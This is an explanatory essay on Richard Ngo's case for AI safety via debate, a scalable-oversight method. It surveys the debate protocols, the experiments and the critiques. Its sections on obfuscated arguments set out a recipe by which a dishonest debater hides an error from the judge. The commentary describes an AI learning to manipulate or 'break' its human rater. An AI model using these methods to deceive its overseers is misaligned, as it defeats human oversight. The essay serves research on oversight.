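# Richard Ngo's case for AI safety via debate

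## The debate proposal and the nine points of Ngo's post

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Richard Ngo (2021) thought much less of debate when he first read about it, but in *Why I'm excited about Debate* he gave nine reasons for backing it.

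### Answers that nobody can check

Developers need a way to score what an AI system does in order to train it. In Go, the rules supply the score. In other tasks, a person can show the system what to do, or at least recognise a good result. For example, someone who cannot steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. Neither approach works when people cannot tell good results from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes such tasks as "beyond human scale". Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy does, but a system would learn very slowly from such feedback.

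In practice, developers often use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes strongly enough for satisfaction scores may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Human approval of answers has the same problem. If the rater cannot distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one, training rewards plausible answers whether or not they are correct.

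Debate uses a second AI to point out flaws in the first one's answer. In its 2018 announcement *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI compared this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors know less than either witness but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

### How a debate runs

In the simplest version the game goes as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
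3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps with the instruction to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The debaters receive their rewards. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater learns to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The two debaters can be copies of one neural network that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. People don't need to judge every debate, because developers can train another model to predict human verdicts and have it judge most debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

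Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate after Bob's first move would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

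The rules are stricter than those of ordinary conversation. If Alice responded to Bali with "no, Hawaii", that would be reasonable between friends planning a trip, but in this game she should lose, since Bali was enough to defeat her first answer. This strictness keeps debates short, because the debaters follow a single line of argument and never have to list every relevant consideration. It also gives each debater a reason to open with its best answer.

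The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope training will reach an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They regard the claim as empirical, and it might hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

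### What a limited judge could settle in theory

The theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which serves as a rough definition of "feasible". P is the class of problems that such an algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The search can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. PSPACE, which nearly all computer scientists believe is larger still, contains every problem that a computer can solve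 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and ask which questions it can settle with different kinds of help. On its own, H can answer only questions in P. If one AI, Alice, may offer a solution *x* for H to check, the question becomes whether some *x* exists that H accepts, which is NP. A person who judges an AI's answers directly is in this position. If a second AI, Bob, may reply with an objection *y*, Alice wins only if she has an *x* that H accepts whatever *y* Bob chooses, or ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula and allows harder problems. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question,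 optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, because by a standard theorem all such problems can take this alternating form.

Their example of counting prime numbers helps explain the result. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below about a billion. Alice gives a total and a figure for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about thirty rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge does only a little arithmetic, yet Alice cannot get away with a false total, provided that Bob always knows where the error is.

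The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take from it that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit how capable a well-supervised system can be.

### The test on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise a digit from a few non-black pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

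The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then compared its scores for the two digits. Neither side could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. A search program, rather than trained networks, chose the debaters' moves, simulating 10,000 continuations each time. The program tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them succeeded, so the honest side gained no advantage from the judge choosing between only two digits.

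| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not tied to one digit | Honest side wins, both digits declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. About half of the improvement with six pixels, and over two-thirds with four, depended on making the liar commit to one digit. Without that commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so the liar could adapt its story during the game.

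The experiment differs considerably from the situation it models, because the debaters knew more than the judge but were not better at reasoning, and because a pixel, unlike a sentence, cannot be false. Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which two debaters described a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who could not see it. The debaters could say anything, and each could reveal one real pixel. The honest side usually won, but the games were informal and Irving and colleagues published no figures.

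### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Ngo compares debate with two other approaches to the same problem, both also from 2018. The first, iterated amplification, comes from Christiano and colleagues. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines the answers. This team does somewhat better than the model alone. Developers then train the model to give the team's answer directly, and repeat the process with copies of the improved model. At the start the model's answers are useless and it learns only what the person can answer unaided, but the range of questions widens with each round. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of that person. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network, with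 a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers.

Leike and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. In plain reward modelling, developers train one model to predict how people would rate an outcome and use its predictions to reward a second model. The recursive version gives people AI helpers, trained in earlier rounds, to assist them with outcomes they cannot easily rate. For example, training a system to write fantasy novels would require somebody to read and assess every novel it produced. Helpers could summarise the plot, track how the characters develop and check the grammar, each of which is simpler than writing the book. Leike and colleagues consider this a form of iterated amplification. They leave open whether the helpers' small mistakes would disappear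 or grow from one round to the next.

In both methods the AI helpers work for the person, whereas in debate they work against each other. Irving and colleagues expect debate and amplification to handle a similar range of questions in theory, but they think debate has an advantage when a person could not think of the right subquestion to ask, because an opponent trained to win has a strong incentive to find it.

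### What Ngo argued in January 2021

Ngo published his post on 15 January 2021 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He had been a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team, then spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that later interviewed him. He left the PhD in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI.

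Ngo now called debate "probably the most exciting existing safety research direction". He had earlier doubted it for two main reasons. He expected systems that only answer questions to be fairly safe anyway, so debate seemed to help least where the danger was greatest. He also thought it impractical, because debates between people are not very good at reaching the truth.

The first three of his points are strategic and concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

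1. An AGI that only answers questions would be very useful even if it could not compete commercially with one that acts in the world, because most of the value of a scientific advance is in the ideas, and because it could help people work out how to build safe agents.
2. Debate could make question-answering systems more capable as well as safer, since it lets people judge answers by much simpler criteria than whether the answer as a whole is good.
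3. Debate is a natural model for dealing with any AGI, because people will want to question such systems about their plans and run the replies past other systems.

The next three are technical.

4. A single line of debate between very strong debaters can be good evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, in the way that one game between strong Go players is evidence about who was winning at the start.
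5. Human reasoning tracks the truth reasonably well even though, on a theory Ngo finds fairly persuasive, it evolved for justifying oneself and convincing others, so debate may also do so with imperfect incentives.
6. Debate passes most of a test that Ngo applies to safety methods, which is to ask whether the method would have made humans safer if something had applied it throughout their evolution.

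The last three points are about how to evaluate safety methods. In them, Ngo responds to a recent post by Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, which reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate.

7. Debate is more specific than iterated amplification in general, which makes it easier for researchers to run experiments on it and to spot its flaws.
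8. The negative results are not too discouraging, because the physics questions in those experiments were unusually confusing and the debaters could not support their claims with empirical predictions.
9. The negative results also reflect too high a standard, since a method that gave reliable access to even part of what a model knows would be useful.

Ngo thinks it is unrealistic to expect debate to draw out everything a model knows, which was Barnes and Christiano's aim, because people know so much that they cannot put into words even when they are trying to help. He also does not claim that debate removes unsafe motives. If debate is only the last stage in training a system that has already learned to do other things, he finds it very unclear whether it would override the motives the system picked up earlier. He is not convinced that debate solves this problem, but he does not think any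 other safety technique does.

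## Judging a whole argument from one line of debate

A hard claim usually rests on several supporting claims, and each of these rests on others. Debate saves the judge work because the debaters follow only one path through this branching argument. This is useful only if the judge can learn something about the other paths from the one debated. Ngo argues in his fourth point that the judge can.

1. The debaters are strong enough to foresee how the lines they do not play would go.
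2. Whoever loses the one line they do play loses the whole debate.
3. A debater with a false claim anywhere in its case can therefore expect its opponent to steer towards that claim and win there.
4. So if a debater wins one line, this is good evidence that no other line would have refuted its claims.

The model for this is Go, where the answer to "who wins from this position?" depends on an exponentially large tree of possible games. One game between sufficiently strong players is still good evidence about the answer, because the loser would have punished any mistake they could see. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that a Go player cannot tamper with the scoring, whereas a debater may be able to exploit the judge.

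Ngo thinks it would be unreasonable to let one exchange settle a debate between people, because human debaters are not good enough and the loser may have missed a reply. People therefore rarely punish small errors, and the errors can build up. He suggests imagining a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every argument. The experts would catch most small mistakes, so any that remained would probably be deliberate, and the judge could fairly make the liar lose the whole debate.

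This is also why he prefers debate to recursive reward modelling here. As he describes it, recursive reward modelling has to run the whole tree of helpers answering subquestions. If every question splits into ten and the splitting goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 questions at the bottom, and a debate would reach one of them. The difference may be smaller in practice. Ngo says Jan Leike, who led the work on recursive reward modelling, seems to have much shallower trees in mind, and a helper trained in an earlier round can answer without rebuilding everything below it. Recursive reward modelling can also train systems that act in the world, but Ngo gives this advantage less weight than he once did.

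### Repeating the debate

Ngo acknowledges that under the strict rule, an honest debater can lose the whole debate through one small slip. He proposes running the debate many times, which is easy with AI systems but impractical with people.

If the honest side wins 60% of independent debates, a majority vote over 101 debates gives the right answer about 98% of the time. But if the judge has a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, that cuts the honest side's chances to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, far worse than a single debate. Repeating the debate reduces random error but amplifies any bias that affects every debate the same way. Real debates would also not be fully independent, since the same models would be arguing before the same judge, so even in the 60% case the gain would probably be smaller.

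The remedy also assumes that the honest debater usually knows what to attack. Experiments with people had already put this in doubt.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in place of AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but free-form debates did not work reliably even with very capable judges who spent about an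 hour.

One problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round the debaters set out their claims and objections, and the next round dealt with just one of the disputed points. The final round decided the whole debate.

This exposed a second problem, ambiguity. In the iceberg debates, "the displacement of the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice together with the trapped air. The dishonest debater's claim was true under one reading and supported the wrong answer under the other, so the debater switched readings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

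The researchers addressed this problem with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answer. If the liar sticks to one meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so human debaters went back and replayed part of the debate when an answer surprised them. In the theoretical model, cross-examination expanded the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

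Barnes and Christiano added other fixes. For example, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next, which stopped them from repeating themselves. They earned points for accurate probabilities as well as for winning, because otherwise a debater who claimed 99.99% would usually beat one who correctly said 98%.

None of this solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side can locate. Barnes encountered an early case while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the mistake in an opposing argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure.

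By late 2020 Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. It asserts the subclaim and that the subclaim implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false conclusion and A any statement with even odds of being true. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is automatically true. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and the debater need not know which. Splitting both again, using new statements that also have even odds of being true, gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of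 splitting there are 1,024 claims, 1,023 of them true.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater cites a standard test which shows that the number is not prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number, which neither debater can do. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would defeat debate, since the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They found it harder to make this kind of distinction in their physics debates.

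The effect on point 4 is easy to calculate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A debater who knows where the flaw is needs only one check, while one who doesn't know and checks 100 steps at random finds it 10% of the time. If each debate examines a single step at random, the honest side wins one debate in a thousand, and a majority vote over many debates will almost always favour the dishonest side. Ngo's first premise fails here because neither debater can foresee which unplayed line contains the refutation.

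The judge cannot reject long arguments either, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree expanded. An expert may find the dishonest argument more suspicious, but if this sense comes from having worked through many similar problems, the expert may be unable to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

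### How far Ngo's replies go

Ngo's eighth point is that the experiments were an unusually hard test of debate. The physics problems are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with physics doctorates, and someone who can solve a problem one way often cannot assess another solution. He suspects that leading physicists might need only a few weeks of practice to refute the misleading arguments. Nobody had systematically shown the transcripts to such people, so he was right that the evidence from these debates was limited. But Barnes and colleagues had favoured questions that their debaters understood deeply, and the recipe for obfuscated arguments does not depend on confusion about the subject. In the RSA-2048 example, both debaters know the right answer with certainty, but that doesn't help them find the error. Greater expertise would make obfuscated arguments harder to build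 in physics but would not rule them out.

He also points out that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. In his rough history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, and science took off once they also began to test predictions. This point seems to merit more weight than his remark about expertise, because a test can refute a conclusion without anybody finding the faulty step. For example, somebody could melt the ice cube and look at the water. But this works only where tests are easy and safe. No such experiment can find a factor of RSA-2048, and carrying out a plan to see whether it is catastrophic would be too dangerous. Ngo expects arguments about harmful actions to have verifiable consequences, which helps if some of these appear early and on a small scale.

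In his ninth point, Ngo accepts the finding but disputes how much it matters. Researchers already knew that debate fails on some problems, such as cryptographic ones whose solutions are very hard to find, and he wants to know how many of the interesting problems are like that. Barnes and Christiano wanted more than the partial access to a model's knowledge that Ngo would settle for. If a model recommends a plan because it predicts certain consequences, they want it to disclose those consequences, since the knowledge that debate fails to reach might include the dangerous part. Partial access is therefore enough for getting useful answers, but not for ruling out hidden harm. It also requires the judge to know which answers are reliable, and later theory has made most of its progress on this problem.

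### Protocols with limits on the argument

The 2018 proof avoided obfuscated arguments by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave the honest debater a realistic amount of computing power. One AI writes out all its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other picks a step it considers wrong, and a person rules on that step. The number of human rulings doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, so a human rater might see only a few sentences of a long contract. The honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with exponentially more. The 2023 proof also covers human judgements that vary at random.

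The honest debater can find any error in this scheme because it can read every step. However, somebody has to write out all the steps, and a conclusion that a model reaches quickly by learned intuition might take an impossibly long argument to justify to a person. Following a single line of debate was meant to avoid writing that argument in full.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an Alignment Forum post, describes a protocol that goes back to the single path but changes what the opponent must do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, not say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In each round, she gains or loses points according to whether Bob's new estimates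 fit his previous one. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimates.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate is then off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Since her reward depends on the size of his error, hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

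*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the proof. An earlier preprint defined a key condition wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The condition is called stability. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ is better. If 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it, then 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, a single error is enough, and ρ is 50. For a proof with 99 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 99.

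An honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly. A dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol is conservative, because Alice also loses on average when her conclusion is true but all her arguments for it are fragile. In practice, the number of subclaims per step has to stay small because Bob's computation grows so fast with it. The theorem's proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him needs the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure.

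Commenters on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post disagreed about how much this changes. Beth Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Jacob Pfau asked why not, since he expected it to be significant news for most people who knew of the problem. Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she saw the difficulty as accepting the honest arguments that look the same. When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, she said that the definition of stability excludes anything in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. Irving agreed with her first comment and added that most experiments since 2018 had been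 too weak to detect the problem.

Barnes seems to be right about the practical problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but they leave open how often that happens. Pfau's point still matters for safety, because a guarantee that liars gain nothing is valuable even if some true answers are lost.

The one attempt to train models this way provides little evidence on either point. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way such models learn, but their models also struggled to produce subclaims relevant to the original claim. Guan and Hou do not think the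 result refutes the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments directly.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After *d* rounds, a person judges the claim the debate has reached.

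In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 supposedly favourable studies are not, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of hitting a false answer. Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. The table applies this bound to arguments that split each claim into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, giving 970,299 claims at the bottom.

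| Form of argument | ρ | Chance that one debate catches a lie | Debates needed to catch it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | about 4 | 1 in 64 | about 290 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Here honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. This holds for every question, not just on average.

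The proof assumes that an honest Alice answers every subclaim correctly, so a single loss exposes a liar. Ngo expected honest debaters to make occasional mistakes. If an honest Alice lost 1% of debates by mistake, she would get through 290 without a loss only about 5% of the time. The judge would then have to compare how often she loses with how often a liar would, which would take many more debates.

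These results change the argument of point 4 considerably. Bob no longer needs to foresee the lines that nobody plays, or even to know which of Alice's answers are false. He only has to understand the structure of her argument, because the line to debate can be chosen at random. But one line is weak evidence, so the judge needs many. *How to Avoid Debate* (Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, 2026) goes further and replaces the two debaters with a single AI that proves its answers to a verifier. One of its two methods relies on a robustness condition that Li and colleagues identify as a special case of their own.

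Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Any such protocol needs about ρ^*d* questions, so judging fragile arguments still takes many questions. The researchers suggest that a better protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they do not know how to design one.

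## Whether true arguments win before a human judge

All these protocols end with a person judging a claim, so they only work if people usually judge correctly. Ngo expects people to do this reasonably well, and his fifth point gives an evolutionary reason. He cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think human reasoning evolved to justify our beliefs to others, convince them and evaluate what they tell us. On this theory, people are overconfident in their own claims partly because overconfidence helped their ancestors win arguments. People can reason about complex scientific questions despite this, so Ngo hopes that debate can also tolerate imperfect incentives.

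He adds that, for safety, reasoning only has to be accurate enough to detect catastrophes, which should be much easier than settling every subtle question.

The example of science supports Ngo's case less than it appears to. He stresses in his eighth point how much science depends on testing predictions, so experiments may deserve much of the credit he gives to argument in his fifth. Detecting catastrophes may also be harder than he suggests, because a debater defending a catastrophic plan has a strong incentive to make it look harmless.

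### Yudkowsky's evolutionary objection

Ngo originally summarised the theory as saying that reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, commented that this "seems obviously false". He imagined people evolving to recognise increasingly sophisticated types of argument. The first person to find a new type convincing gains nothing in debate, because nobody else finds it convincing yet, and may even lose more often by misjudging the audience. The ability to recognise good arguments must therefore, he argued, have spread for some other reason. Yudkowsky added that if arguments served only to sway people, there would be no reason for convincing arguments to help people build a spaceship.

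Ngo agreed with the point about the spaceship and edited his post to say he meant a contest in which speakers try to persuade and listeners try to pick out the more correct arguments. This seems to answer the objection, because a listener who can spot a bad argument benefits immediately. But if people judge arguments well because listeners and persuaders evolved together, the theory gives little reason to expect human judges to cope with debaters far more capable than any human.

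### What happens when a system searches for persuasive sentences

Yudkowsky made this his main objection. He described an AI whose sentences a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. Even assuming that the AI optimizes only for the next rating and cannot seize the rating button, he expected it to learn to "break the operator". He argued that human judgement evolved to withstand about as much persuasive pressure as other humans could apply, and that an AI that gets higher ratings than any human must be searching harder than humans do for whatever earns them.

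In his mathematical version, a sentence's rating is the sum of its true value and the judge's error. If these are independent and normally distributed around zero, the sentence's expected true value is its rating multiplied by the share of the rating's variance that comes from true value.

- If value and error both have variance 1, this share is one half, and a sentence rated 3 has an expected value of 1.5.
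- If the error has variance 10, the share is one eleventh, and a sentence rated 11 has an expected value of only 1.

In both cases the highly rated sentence is still better than average. Yudkowsky worries more that judges make larger errors about some sentences than about others. Suppose the error variance is 1 for 99% of sentences and 10 for the other 1%. Among sentences rated 3, only about 3% come from the high-error group, and the average true value is about 1.5. Among sentences rated 6, about 87% come from that group, and the average true value falls to about 0.9. Beyond a certain point, choosing higher-rated sentences can make the results worse.

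Yudkowsky compared this to early search engines that ranked pages by how often they contained a word such as "omelet". The ranking worked until spammers filled their pages with the word.

Ngo thought he agreed with all of this, and considered it a reason to work on debate. In Yudkowsky's example nobody argues against the AI. Debate adds an opponent, which should let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He accepted that debate would eventually fail too, but hoped it would work for long enough that people could use it to find a method that scales further. He said he had no strong intuitions about whether this hope was justified.

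Another commenter, William_S, suggested limiting what the judge sees. If an AI could submit only single steps of a mathematical proof, and people judged each step without seeing the others, he would not expect the AI to manipulate them. A proof can become more complex without any of its steps becoming harder to check. He was unsure whether arguments on other subjects could work this way. The later protocols that ask a person about one step use the same idea, but they still assume that the person has no bias a debater could exploit on that step.

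Charlie Steiner raised the same problem when he objected to the comparison with Go, arguing that a debater may exploit the judge. He expected a search for winning arguments to find the judge's weaknesses too. Developers could give judges AI assistants to correct these weaknesses, but Steiner thought alignment would then depend mainly on the assistants. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, suggested restricting debate to physics and mathematics. Steiner replied that even there, a debater might win by arguing in a way that people would consider cheating.

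### Experiments with human judges up to 2025

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), judges had 90 seconds with a long story, and reading one argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with them. Results improved when researchers hid the story from the judge and let debaters reveal verified quotations from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% under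 consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help, while the figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

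Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that an opponent can counter the effect Yudkowsky described. However, their main experiments selected the most persuasive of only 16 drafts, which is a much weaker search than training would be. The judges also lacked only information, which a verified quotation can supply, and a judge who lacks the skill to follow an argument needs a different kind of help.

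Researchers at New York University tried to test such a gap in skill by asking people who could not program to judge debates about the output of short programs. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that they dropped the project after two small pilots, mainly because the AI models argued too badly for wrong answers. One debater wrote that its own answer was implausible. The project therefore provides little evidence for or against debate.

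Judges may also have strong opinions before a debate begins. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The AI debaters could cite reference sources. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven percentage points. Over 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

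### Debate without a hidden text

A more recent experiment comes closer to the situation debate is meant for, because the debaters had no special access to a text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

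Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers on each side roughly equal. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers also estimated how juries of three would perform by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate, which gave 72 groups.

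| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%, when guessing would give 50%. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so their final accuracy is not clearly above chance. It is also not clearly above the final accuracy of the consultancy group, which happened to start ten points higher.

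The changed answers are more encouraging. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, judges abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates, a little over 40%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate seems to have helped judges tell true claims from false ones, while consultancy mostly made them more confident in whatever they ended up believing.

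After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a different question on the same subject, to see whether the benefit carried over. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, again not reliably better than guessing.

### Juries and AI judges

Voting produced the highest accuracy for human judges, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the jury shares. Under majority voting, groups in which most members began with the true general belief reached 83.3% accuracy, while groups in which most began with the false one reached 41.7%. Repeating a debate before a biased judge has the same weakness. The jurors in these groups never met, but discussion did not seem to improve accuracy. In a separate condition where people talked after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

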